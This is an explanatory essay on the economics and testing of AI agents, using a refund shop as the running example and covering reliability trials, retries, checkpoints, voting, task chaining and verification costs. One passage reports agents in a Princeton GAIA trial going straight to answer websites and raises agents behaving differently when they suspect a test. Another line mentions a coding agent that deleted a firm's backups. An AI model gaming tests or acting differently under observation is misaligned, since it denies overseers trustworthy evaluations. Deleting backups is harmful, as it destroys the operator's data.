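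Much of the evidence did come from cars in service. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of 58. A difference that large can be detected in far fewer than 11 billion miles. But these figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so we can't use them to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths alone.

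*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock reason as if miles driven were the only evidence of a car's safety. Engineers have other reasons for confidence before the car is driven, and safe driving adds to that confidence. Similarly, if the payment software blocks refunds above $100, the shop doesn't need 30,000 trial runs to rule out a $1,000 refund. But *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence there was before.

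### Give a good agent a fair chance

A trial can also be too small to pass a good agent. One that is right 98% of the time is well above the refund threshold, but has only an 18% chance of getting through 85 refunds without a failure. Larger trials leave room for a few:

| Refunds in the trial | Failures allowed | Chance that a 98% agent passes | Chance that a 99% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
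| 85 | 0 | 18% | 43% |
| 250 | 3 | 26% | 76% |
| 500 | 10 | 58% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 89% | over 99.9% |

The shop doesn't need 95% confidence. At the earlier prices, dropping the reviewer from an agent that is really 95% reliable costs an extra $2.20 a refund, and keeping her for one that is 98% reliable wastes $2.12. The two mistakes cost about the same, so the shop has little financial reason to guard much more strictly against the first. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level 20 refunds without a failure would be enough. But such a short test would be a poor way to save money if a failure might really cost far more than $200.

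### Repeat some cases, but don't count them twice

Testing ten refunds 30 times each provides less evidence than testing 300 separate refunds. If the agent always gets the same result on the same refund, the 300 runs test only ten cases, and a clean record rules out only failure rates above 26%. Even if the correlation between repeated runs is 0.5, the 300 runs provide only about as much evidence as 19 separate refunds.

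Repeats are useful for measuring how consistent an agent is. Researchers report this with two similar-looking figures: pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the two soon move apart:

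| Attempts | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 10.7% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the 99.97%, but that figure is irrelevant to a shop that issues each refund once. More attempts help only if a person or program can identify a correct one before it takes effect.

Another agent might always succeed on the same 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Both of its figures would stay at 80% however many attempts it made. The break-even formula gives the same result for both agents, but the consistent one is easier to manage because the shop can find out which refunds that agent gets wrong and give them to the clerk.

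### What Princeton's researchers found

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, argue that a success rate leaves out much of what makes an agent dependable. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they measured four properties:

- consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost
- robustness: whether the agent still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request
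- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often it breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how much harm that does

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted the 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, files and reasoning. They did each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded instructions, changed formats and made tools fail.

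Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools but did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench, which may be the most relevant finding for a refund shop.

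How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and has a reliability score of 0.69 out of 1, while the most accurate gets 80.0% right and scores 0.85. The gain in accuracy looks far larger, but the least accurate agent had much less room to improve on reliability. The most accurate agent's failure rate is 76% lower and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 52% smaller, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

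The consistency score also needs careful interpretation. For each task it is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and five failures score a perfect 1. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of zero, because five runs can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided by chance. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster, so a buyer has to check safety separately.

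### How many nines?

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that in unsupervised, high-stakes work, how an agent fails matters until its accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach that level, but acknowledged that they could be wrong. They thought it was a mistake to project the agents' reliability scores along a straight line, which would reach 100% in three years, partly because they expected going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

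The break-even formula can put a dollar figure on "high-stakes." At the refund shop's prices for review, a threshold of 99.9% corresponds to a failure cost of about $6,300, and 99.999% to about $625,000. Those figures are reasonable for a damaged database or a serious accident, but far too high for most refunds. An agent that is right 90% of the time can work alone if a failure costs less than about $82. Rabanser and colleagues' remark that a 90% agent with unpredictable failures may be unacceptable without supervision is therefore true only of jobs where failures are expensive enough.

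The nature of failures matters however reliable the agent is. If each failure costs $1 million, a 99.999% reliable agent still loses an average of $10 a run, so a $5 review that catches 80% of failures is still worth having. The shop could hardly test for that level of reliability, because it would need about 300,000 clean runs, which would take 25 years at 1,000 refunds a month.

### What a trial can miss

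If one refund in 500 involves a gift card, a trial of 1,000 refunds will include about two of them. Two successes rule out only a failure rate above 78%. Drug researchers apply the rule of three separately to groups such as the elderly, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The shop can do the same for any kind of refund where mistakes would be expensive. To show a 99% success rate on gift cards, it would need to test about 300 gift card refunds without a failure. It should then weight the results by how common each kind of refund is, or the extra gift cards will distort the overall success rate.

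Requests also change after the trial, as customers find new ways to describe a problem. If an agent with a 98% success rate lost 2% of its successes to unfamiliar wording, its rate would drop to 96%, below the threshold. Rerunning part of the trial with reworded requests would give some warning of such a drop.

An update to the model can make earlier results out of date. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of its recorded miles may come from cars unlike the ones it runs now. The shop should ask its supplier for advance notice of updates and keep a set of old cases to run through each new version. Most results will match the previous version's, so a checker can concentrate on those that differ.

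Agents may also behave differently if they recognize a test. Princeton's researchers found that some file paths in their GAIA trial contained the test's name, and that agents had often gone straight to websites that held the answers. The researchers removed the name and blocked the sites. It would be harder to detect an agent that took extra care because it suspected it was being tested. The shop can use realistic names and order numbers, but comparing the trial with later audits of live refunds is a better check. If the agent failed on 1% of refunds in the trial and 4% in the audits, the trial was too easy or the agent treated it differently.

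### Release in stages, and decide when to stop

Even after a successful trial, the shop can hand over refunds in stages. The agent can start by preparing refunds for the clerk to approve, which adds to the evidence before any of its mistakes take effect. It can then issue small refunds alone. If a failure on these costs $60, the threshold is only 84.4%, and 18 clean runs are enough to show that the agent clears it. Larger refunds can follow as the evidence grows. Waymo expands in a similar way, moving from closed courses to phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

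At each stage, the shop should set an error budget, which is the most it will lose to the agent's failures in a given period before it brings back review. If the agent issues 1,000 refunds a week, a budget based on the review threshold would be about $7,000 a week, the break-even loss from about 35 failures. A budget in dollars is better than a count of failures, because one $7,000 mistake should use it all up.

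Silent failures may never show up in that total, so the shop also needs a rule based on its random audits. Suppose it audits 100 refunds a week, finds every failure among them, and brings back review if six or more are wrong. An agent with a 98% success rate would trigger the rule by bad luck about once in 65 weeks. If its success rate fell to 90%, the rule would have a 94% chance of catching the drop in the first week. A fall to 95% would take two or three weeks to catch on average, but would cost much less per week.

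Some failures are serious enough to act on before measuring how often they happen, and the shop can often withdraw the agent from just one kind of work. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars kept working on surface streets, where their safety record was strong. That record was weak evidence about freeways because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeway driving.

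This was the second withdrawal of the year. Waymo had paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Sataua reports that California will now keep the restriction until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to such hazards. A shop whose agent mishandles gift cards should likewise return those refunds to the clerk and let the agent keep handling the others. The agent should pass a new trial before it resumes gift-card refunds, using cases that nobody used to develop the fix.

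## Raise reliability with checks, retries and undo

Suppose the trial shows that the refund agent is right only 80% of the time. It would cost $41 a refund working alone, barely less than the clerk's $44, and $17.20 if she reviewed its work. The shop could wait for a better model, or it could have a program check each refund before the money is sent and make the agent try again when the check fails. Under favorable conditions, this would cut the cost to $6.81 a refund, less than the cost of using an agent that is right 95% of the time and having the clerk review its work.

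### Let the agent try again

Retries are safe only if the agent prepares each refund as a draft and no money moves until the checker accepts the draft. Otherwise a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

With a perfect checker, the chance of success within *k* tries is the pass@k figure from the trial, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time reaches 99.2% with three tries. If it can keep trying until it succeeds, it needs an average of 1.25 runs per success, so retries add about 25 cents to the cost of each refund.

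Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the program accepts 95% of correct refunds and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 first attempts, it accepts 760 of the 800 correct refunds and 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so 97.4% of the refunds it accepts are right. That is above the 96.5% threshold, and the clerk doesn't need to review them. If the checker accepts a share *g* of good results and a share *b* of bad ones, the share of accepted results that are right is

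*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that more tries can't raise this share. They only make the checker more likely to accept something. With three tries, 96.4% of refunds go out right, 2.5% go out wrong, and the clerk handles the remaining 1.1%.

All this assumes that every refund is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always gets 80% of refunds right and always gets the other 20% wrong. Retries gain almost nothing on the easy refunds, and on the hard ones each retry gives the checker another chance to accept a bad result. With three tries, it accepts 27% of the hard refunds, and with ten it accepts 65%. In the table, the clerk does any refund that never passes:

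| Tries allowed | Accepted refunds that are right, equal difficulty | Average cost | Accepted refunds that are right, one in five impossible | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | $14.68 | 97.4% | $14.68 |
| 3 | 97.4% | $6.81 | 93.7% | $18.64 |
| 10 | 97.4% | $6.41 | 86.0% | $31.27 |

At these prices, a retry is worthwhile only if the agent has at least a 29% chance of getting that refund right. When all refunds are equally difficult, the chance after a rejection is still 80%. In the mixed case it drops to 18%, because most rejected refunds are ones the agent can't get right. The shop should therefore pass rejected refunds in the mixed case to the clerk after one try.

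Real tasks often resemble the mixed case. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. Iyengar reports a similar pattern with Llama-3-8B, an older and much smaller model, which solved math problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. Using the model's actual success rate on each problem, the figure is only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

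Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how retries are affected when a checker accepts wrong results. They had models attempt programming problems up to 200 times, used a basic set of tests as the checker, and then ran stricter tests to find wrong programs that the checker had accepted. Even when extra attempts cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong, so some of these models could never match a single attempt by a stronger model. A team considering a cheap model with many retries should first compare the cheap model's accepted results with the expensive model's first attempts.

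A second check can help more than another try. If the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, and the shop requires both to accept a refund, 99.7% of accepted refunds are right. But if both checks are AI models reading the same draft, they may make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of math problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A program that compares the payment with the order record is a better second check because it uses different evidence.

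The best mix of tries, models and checks varies too much for a rule of thumb. Iyengar's method estimates the error rates from a small trial with known answers and uses them to choose the mix. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

### Save progress at checkpoints

Retrying a whole job wastes the parts that went right. An agent that closes a shop's accounts in 100 steps, and gets each step right 99% of the time, finishes without a mistake 36.6% of the time. If a checker inspects the work only at the end and the agent starts again after each failure, it takes an average of 273 steps to produce correct accounts. If a checker inspects the work every ten steps and the agent goes back only to the last good checkpoint, the average falls to about 111 steps.

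Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the general formula. With *n* steps, step reliability *s*, a check every *m* steps and a check that costs as much as *c* steps, the average cost in steps is

(*n*/*m*) × (*m* + *c*) / *s*^*m*

The figures of 273 and 111 don't include the work of checking. If a check takes as much work as one step, the best spacing is still about every ten steps, and the total rises to 122. Checking after every step would bring the total to 202, because the shop would run 90 more checks but avoid redoing very little work.

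Checking less often can be cheaper when a person does the checks. If the agent's 100 steps cost $1 in total and the clerk charges $5 to inspect any segment, checking once at the end costs about $16.40 per correct set of accounts, compared with $18.20 for checking halfway as well. The earlier advice to check every 32 steps was for work where somebody had to repair mistakes by hand and repairs grew more expensive with delay. When the shop can discard bad work and rerun it, frequent checks are worthwhile only if they are cheap.

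Zhao and colleagues tested checkpoints on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on 16-digit numbers, each using the previous answer. The model got about 5% of steps wrong. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. With a check every four steps, it completed 99 of another 100 correctly, but each chain took the equivalent of 25.2 steps on average instead of 16. The checks were easier because a program had already combined each group of four calculations into one, which is possible for few office tasks.

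A bad checkpoint is worse than a missed error at the end, because later retries start from it. If the checks run every ten steps and miss one bad segment in ten, the agent closes the accounts correctly about 90% of the time. That is far better than 36.6% without checks, but still too low for a job where a failure costs $20,000. The agent must also be able to undo what it changed since the last checkpoint. It can restore a spreadsheet, but it can't undo an email to a supplier.

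### Vote on every step

When no checker exists, the shop can run the same step several times and take the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every one correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model.

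Each move went to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has a chance *s* on each vote and all the wrong votes go to one rival, the right answer wins by a lead of *v* votes with probability

*s*^*v* / (*s*^*v* + (1 − *s*)^*v*)

At 99% step reliability, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer:

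| Lead required | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | about zero |
| 2 | 99.0% | about zero |
| 3 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

Requiring a two-vote lead takes just over two votes per step on average. If these assumptions held for the accounts, the shop could raise its agent's success rate from 36.6% to 99% for roughly twice the running cost.

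The puzzle suited voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were all small and similar, the disk positions gave the next copy everything it needed, and a program could check whether two answers matched. Most importantly, the model rarely got the same step wrong twice. When it attempted 10,000 sampled steps twice, it got none of them wrong both times.

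MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task, and that nobody knows how many important jobs can be divided into steps this small.

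Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, in which two rows of checkers swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time and all its errors agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct decision to 23%. Solving each move separately failed on puzzles with more than 11 checkers a side, although a puzzle with 12 a side takes only 168 moves.

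Pushkin and Abbé reached 13 a side by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its first votes differed. Looking ahead sometimes exposed a bad move that seemed fine on its own. They also found that different models did poorly on different moves, so a mixed group might outperform copies of one model.

Mixing models often helps less than hoped. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three models that were each about 82% accurate at deciding how bets on real events had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have raised accuracy by nine points, to about 91%, but the actual gain was one point. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates the limit for agents that are 80% accurate, using correlations measured between models from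 different families. Even with infinitely many voters, between 21% and 90% of a single agent's errors would remain. Accuracy would then be between 82% and 96%, still below the refund shop's threshold.

### How finely to divide the work

Dividing a job also creates handovers, where agents can lose information. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, compared ways to divide the job of deciding which sales tax applies to a cross-border invoice, which is similar to the shop's accounts work. One agent doing all five parts got 72.0% of cases right, and five agents doing one part each got 77.0%. Two arrangements in between both got 83.0%.

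The pattern is plausible but uncertain, since the study had only 40 invented cases and the advantage over five agents didn't meet the standard Santos had set beforehand. The study's failure tests are more useful. Restarting an agent after a timeout worked well in every arrangement. When Santos inserted a false record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and fell most where the work was most divided. A format check wouldn't catch this kind of error, because it can detect that a tax rate is missing but not that it is wrong.

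*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, and up to 70.0% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A refund agent already succeeds much more often than that, so the shop has more to gain from a good checker than from a team of agents.

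### Make failures cheaper

Checks and retries raise the success rate. The shop can also lower the failure cost, which lowers the break-even rate.

Suppose the shop can recall wrong payments the next day, at a cost of $30 each, and finds 60% of them in time. The other 40% still cost $200 each, so the average cost of a failure falls from $200 to $98, which lowers the review threshold from 96.5% to 92.0%. A 95% agent now costs $5.90 per refund without review and $7.78 with it, so the shop can drop the reviewer even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. If the shop could recall 90% of wrong payments, the threshold would fall to 76.9%, and even the 80% agent could work without review.

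Undo works only if somebody notices the error while it is still reversible. The ability to recall payments doesn't help if an overpayment looks normal and nobody notices it, and reversing a wrong refusal won't bring back a customer who has already left.

Spending limits matter most for rare disasters, such as the one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million that raised the review threshold to 99.7%. If the agent's payment account limits the loss to $1,000, this risk adds ten cents to the average cost of a run instead of $100, and the threshold falls back to about 96.6%. The limit also blocks some legitimate refunds, but if these are 2% of the total, sending them to the clerk adds less than $1 to the average cost.

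The limit has to cover the right quantity. With a cap of $100 per refund, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day can still send up to $100,000 a day to the wrong people. The shop also needs a daily cap, but neither cap prevents the agent from insulting customers or refusing valid claims.

Narrow permissions make some kinds of failure impossible. If the payment system can send money only to the card that paid for the order, a fraudster can't persuade the agent to pay a different account. PocketOS could have restored its database much sooner if its coding agent had been unable to delete the backups.

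A sandbox is a copy of the shop's systems, kept apart from the real ones, where the agent can work without affecting customers. Retries and checkpoints are safe there because the shop can throw away a failed attempt. But the sandbox protects the shop only until somebody releases the work, and only if the agent can't get out, so the shop should also limit the agent's permissions inside it.

### When retries cost more than a person

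Retrying a refund is cheap because each run costs $1. Longer jobs cost more per attempt and fail more often. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator that accompanies forum posts on the economics of agents, compares the cost of one successful result from an agent with the cost of a person doing the job.

If an agent has a half-life of *H* hours and costs *c* per hour of human working time, its cost per success on a task of *t* hours is

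*ct* × 2^(*t*/*H*)

A person paid *w* an hour costs *wt*. The person's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's grows exponentially because it needs more and more attempts. The agent is cheaper only on tasks shorter than

*H* × log₂(*w*/*c*)

The calculator's starting values are 80 steps per hour at 22 cents each, a half-life of five hours and a human wage of $150 an hour. The limit is then about 15 hours. Halving the price of a step extends it by only one half-life, or five hours, whereas doubling the half-life doubles it. The calculator also offers a Weibull curve on which the hazard rate falls during a run, with a shape parameter of 0.7. The last column adds a free and perfect check every four hours:

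| Task length | Person | Agent, constant hazard | Agent, falling hazard | Agent, constant hazard, with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $369 | $245 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $2,588 | $1,346 | $490 |
| 24 hours | $3,600 | $11,767 | $3,375 | $735 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,224 | $13,744 | $1,226 |

The five-hour half-life is out of date for METR's software tasks. METR measured a half-life of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which would raise the limit to 37 hours. But OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours from its researchers' own work implies a half-life of only 2.7 hours and a limit of about eight hours.

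The model's treatment of failure matters more. It includes the full cost of every attempt, as if nobody noticed a mistake until the end, and assumes the agent then starts again from nothing. If the agent stopped as soon as it went wrong, the 40-hour task would cost about $32,000 instead of $180,000, which is still far too much and still grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the agent can resume from a checkpoint, the cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, as it does for a person. Even if a person paid $150 an hour spent 48 minutes checking each four-hour segment, the total would be about $3,300, roughly half the cost of a person doing the job.

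Splitting the 40-hour task into ten four-hour segments cuts the cost per success from $13,744 to about $1,270 on the calculator's curve, if the shop can check and retry each segment. Without retries, splitting lowers the chance of success, because the hazard rate falls during a run and each new segment starts again at the riskiest part. The agent has a 5.1% chance of completing the task in one run, but only a 0.3% chance of getting all ten segments right at the first attempt.

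These savings depend heavily on the quality of the checks. At a five-hour half-life, 43% of four-hour segments go wrong. If a reviewer caught 80% of the bad ones, only about a quarter of finished tasks would be entirely correct. The shop can get closer to the low figures when it closes its accounts, because a bank statement exposes many errors at once. It would struggle to do so with a 40-hour market forecast, because there is no similar record to check the first four hours of work against.

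## Choose which steps to hand over, and see who bears the risk

Most jobs mix steps that an agent does well with steps it does badly. Giving each step to whoever does it more cheaply, the clerk or the agent, can waste money, because one bad step can ruin good work in the others and because the clerk has to check the agent's work each time it comes back to her.

### Reliability is worth more when the other steps are good

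The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the seals called O-rings, failed at a low temperature. The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the disaster to introduce a model of work in which a mistake in any task can destroy much of the product's value. If task *i* preserves a share *q*ᵢ of that value on average, the expected value of the product is

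*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *V* is its value when every task goes perfectly. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw that always takes 5% off its price.

This is the step formula again, with room for partial failures. Kremer's main point is that improving one step is worth more when the other steps are more reliable. Suppose one step improves from 90% to 99% reliability. If the other steps all go right together only half the time, the job's success rate rises by 4.5 percentage points. If they do so 95% of the time, it rises by almost 8.6 points. At $200 a failure, the improvement is worth $9 per job in the first case and about $17 in the second. A business with careful staff therefore loses more by adding an unreliable agent, and should pay more for a reliable one.

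To explain wages and the gap between rich and poor countries, Kremer assumed that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one. That assumption can fail for agents, because several cheap attempts can replace one expensive attempt when the shop has a good checker.

In another version of the model, workers do the tasks in order and throw away anything already spoiled. The most reliable people should then do the last steps, where a mistake destroys the most finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure. He added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A shop could similarly have the agent start a job and the clerk finish it, but only if she can see the agent's early mistakes. A wrong opening balance can go unnoticed through every later step of the accounts, so entering that balance may need the more reliable worker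 even though it comes first.

### When the agent should do a step it is bad at

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, let a firm do each step in one of three ways. A person can do it manually. The AI can do it and a person can check the result, which they call augmentation. Or the AI can do it and pass the result straight to its own next step, which they call automation. A chain is a run of AI steps with one check at the end. If that check costs *t*, and the AI repeats the whole chain until the result passes, the average cost is

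*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Their example has three unnamed steps, which could be parts of closing a shop's accounts. The costs are for the clerk's time, and the agent's own running cost is zero:

| Step | Clerk does it | One check of the agent's work | Agent's success rate | Agent with a check, until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match payments to orders | $25 | $25 | 95% | $26.32 |
| Settle a disputed payment | $6 | $3.50 | 30% | $11.67 |
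| Write the summary | $8 | $4 | 90% | $4.44 |

If each step is assigned separately, the cheapest choice is for the clerk to do the first two and the agent the third, for a total of $35.44. But if the agent does all three and the clerk checks only the finished summary, the total is $15.59. The agent gets through all three steps successfully on only 26% of attempts, so she has to check about four summaries, but at $4 each, those checks cost less than matching the payments once.

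The agent is much worse than the clerk at settling the dispute. But if she settles it, she must first either check the agent's matching for $25 or do the matching herself. Leaving the dispute to the agent removes two handovers and two checks. Nearly all the saving comes from the expensive matching step. If the clerk were going to match the payments anyway, giving the agent the dispute as well as the summary would raise the total to $39.81.

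The result depends heavily on the final check, which Demirer and colleagues assume is perfect. It seems optimistic to expect a $4 check of a summary to catch a mismatched payment two steps earlier. If the check caught 80% of failures, 37% of the summaries the clerk accepted would be wrong, compared with 2% if she did the first two steps herself without error. The chain would then be worthwhile only if a wrong summary cost less than about $74. Before removing the checks in the middle of a job, a shop should plant errors in the early steps and see how many its reviewer catches at the end.

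### Why the gains can come suddenly

Consider only the last two steps, and suppose that a better model improves the agent at both. In Demirer and colleagues' example, the hard step is 11 times as difficult as the easy one, in the sense that the agent's success rate on it is the easy step's rate raised to the 11th power:

| Success rate, easy step | Success rate, hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
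|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.1% | Clerk does both | $14.00 |
| 85% | 17% | Agent does the easy step | $10.71 |
| 90% | 31% | Agent does the easy step | $10.44 |
| 95% | 57% | Agent does both, with one check | $7.40 |

Improving the easy step from 85% to 90% saves 26 cents. The next five points save $3.04, because at about 92% it becomes cheaper to hand over both steps. After that switch, every improvement in the model makes both steps cheaper, although the switch itself doesn't cause a sudden drop in cost. A shop that gained little from its last upgrade could save much more with the next one.

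Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, when a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, she spends the time saved on her remaining tasks. Automating one task therefore changes the return from automating the others, and a firm may need to automate several at once even if machines improve smoothly.

The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit the AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest plan is for a person to do all four, at $28. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to $24.24. A shop can sometimes group its steps this way, for example by having the clerk settle all disputed payments before the agent starts on the accounts.

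### Do people hand over neighboring steps?

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 872 American occupations, using Anthropic's published data on the tasks people do with its Claude models. The government's list of tasks for each occupation doesn't follow the order in which people do them, so the researchers had a language model put them in sequence. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before it did, and likewise if the task just after it did. When they compared tasks within related occupations or of the same type, the difference fell to between four and six points. In those comparisons, tasks two places away made no clear difference.

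AI tasks also came in longer runs than chance would produce, averaging 1.45 tasks. The average was 1.16 in a separate collection of business processes, where practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. These processes used AI for fewer of their steps when the AI-suitable steps were more scattered, but the occupations showed no clear effect of this kind.

Demirer and colleagues call these results associations rather than causal effects. A worker who likes using AI might use it for several tasks in a row and still check each one. The data also can't show whether anyone checked the work between steps, because the analysis combines tasks that AI did alone with tasks it did with a person. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, so more than half of the runs must have been single tasks rather than chains. The usage data was published in 2025, and chains may have become longer as agents improved.

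### Automation gets cheaper faster than checking

A chain saves money by removing checks that the firm doesn't need. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that firms will also be tempted to drop checks that society needs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work independently across a wide range of tasks.) They compare two costs for each task.

The cost to automate is what the firm pays for an agent to do the task. It falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what the firm pays for a person to establish that the result is right, which they write as

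*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long the truth takes to come out and *S* is the expert's experience. A coding error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years.

The firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a person, and checks the result if the check costs no more than the firm is willing to pay. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone. Their "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. They acknowledge that the gap can be misleading. If agents can affordably do half of all tasks and people can affordably check only the other half, the gap is zero, even though nobody can afford to check anything the agents do.

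For refunds, the verification budget is the average amount a review saves. With a 95% agent and the usual prices, this is $7.20, so a $5 review is worth paying for. But reviewers learn to recognize mistakes partly by doing the work themselves. If agents took over half of that practice and training didn't replace it, then in the model reviewers' experience would eventually halve and the cost of a check would double to $10. Since a check would then cost more than it saves, the shop would stop reviewing even though its agent hadn't improved.

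Unchecked failures can accumulate because the savings come immediately and the losses come later. In Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini compares the hidden risk to "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody has to fix later. He also says competition pushes firms to deploy systems before people have fully checked them.

The model's central claim is partly an assumption. Catalini and colleagues take the growth of computing power, wages and, in the core model, verification budgets as given. Murray reports measurements that they cite, including a rise in coding agents' scores on SWE-bench from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, and a fall of around 16% in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI. The SWE-bench scores show that agents improved quickly, and the fall in employment fits the idea that fewer people are gaining experience. Neither measures the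 cost of checking or the amount of hidden risk. Checking can get cheaper, as it did in Ahuja's tests when the AI gave its sources and stated its confidence.

Leaving work unchecked is sometimes the right choice. A shop is right to drop a $10 review that prevents only $7.20 in losses, as long as that figure includes everyone's losses, not just its own.

### When a firm's threshold is too low

A firm that looks only at its own accounts will use the part of the failure cost that it bears. For the refund agent, with a total failure cost of $200, this changes the review threshold as follows:

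| Part of the $200 that the shop bears | Review threshold |
|---|---|
| $200 | 96.5% |
| $160 | 95.5% |
| $100 | 92.2% |
| $60 | 84.4% |
| $25 | any success rate |

In the earlier breakdown, customers bore $40 of the $200 cost of a failure. A shop that ignored their losses would let a 96% reliable agent work alone. For each refund, this would save the shop about 52 cents and cost its customers $1.28.

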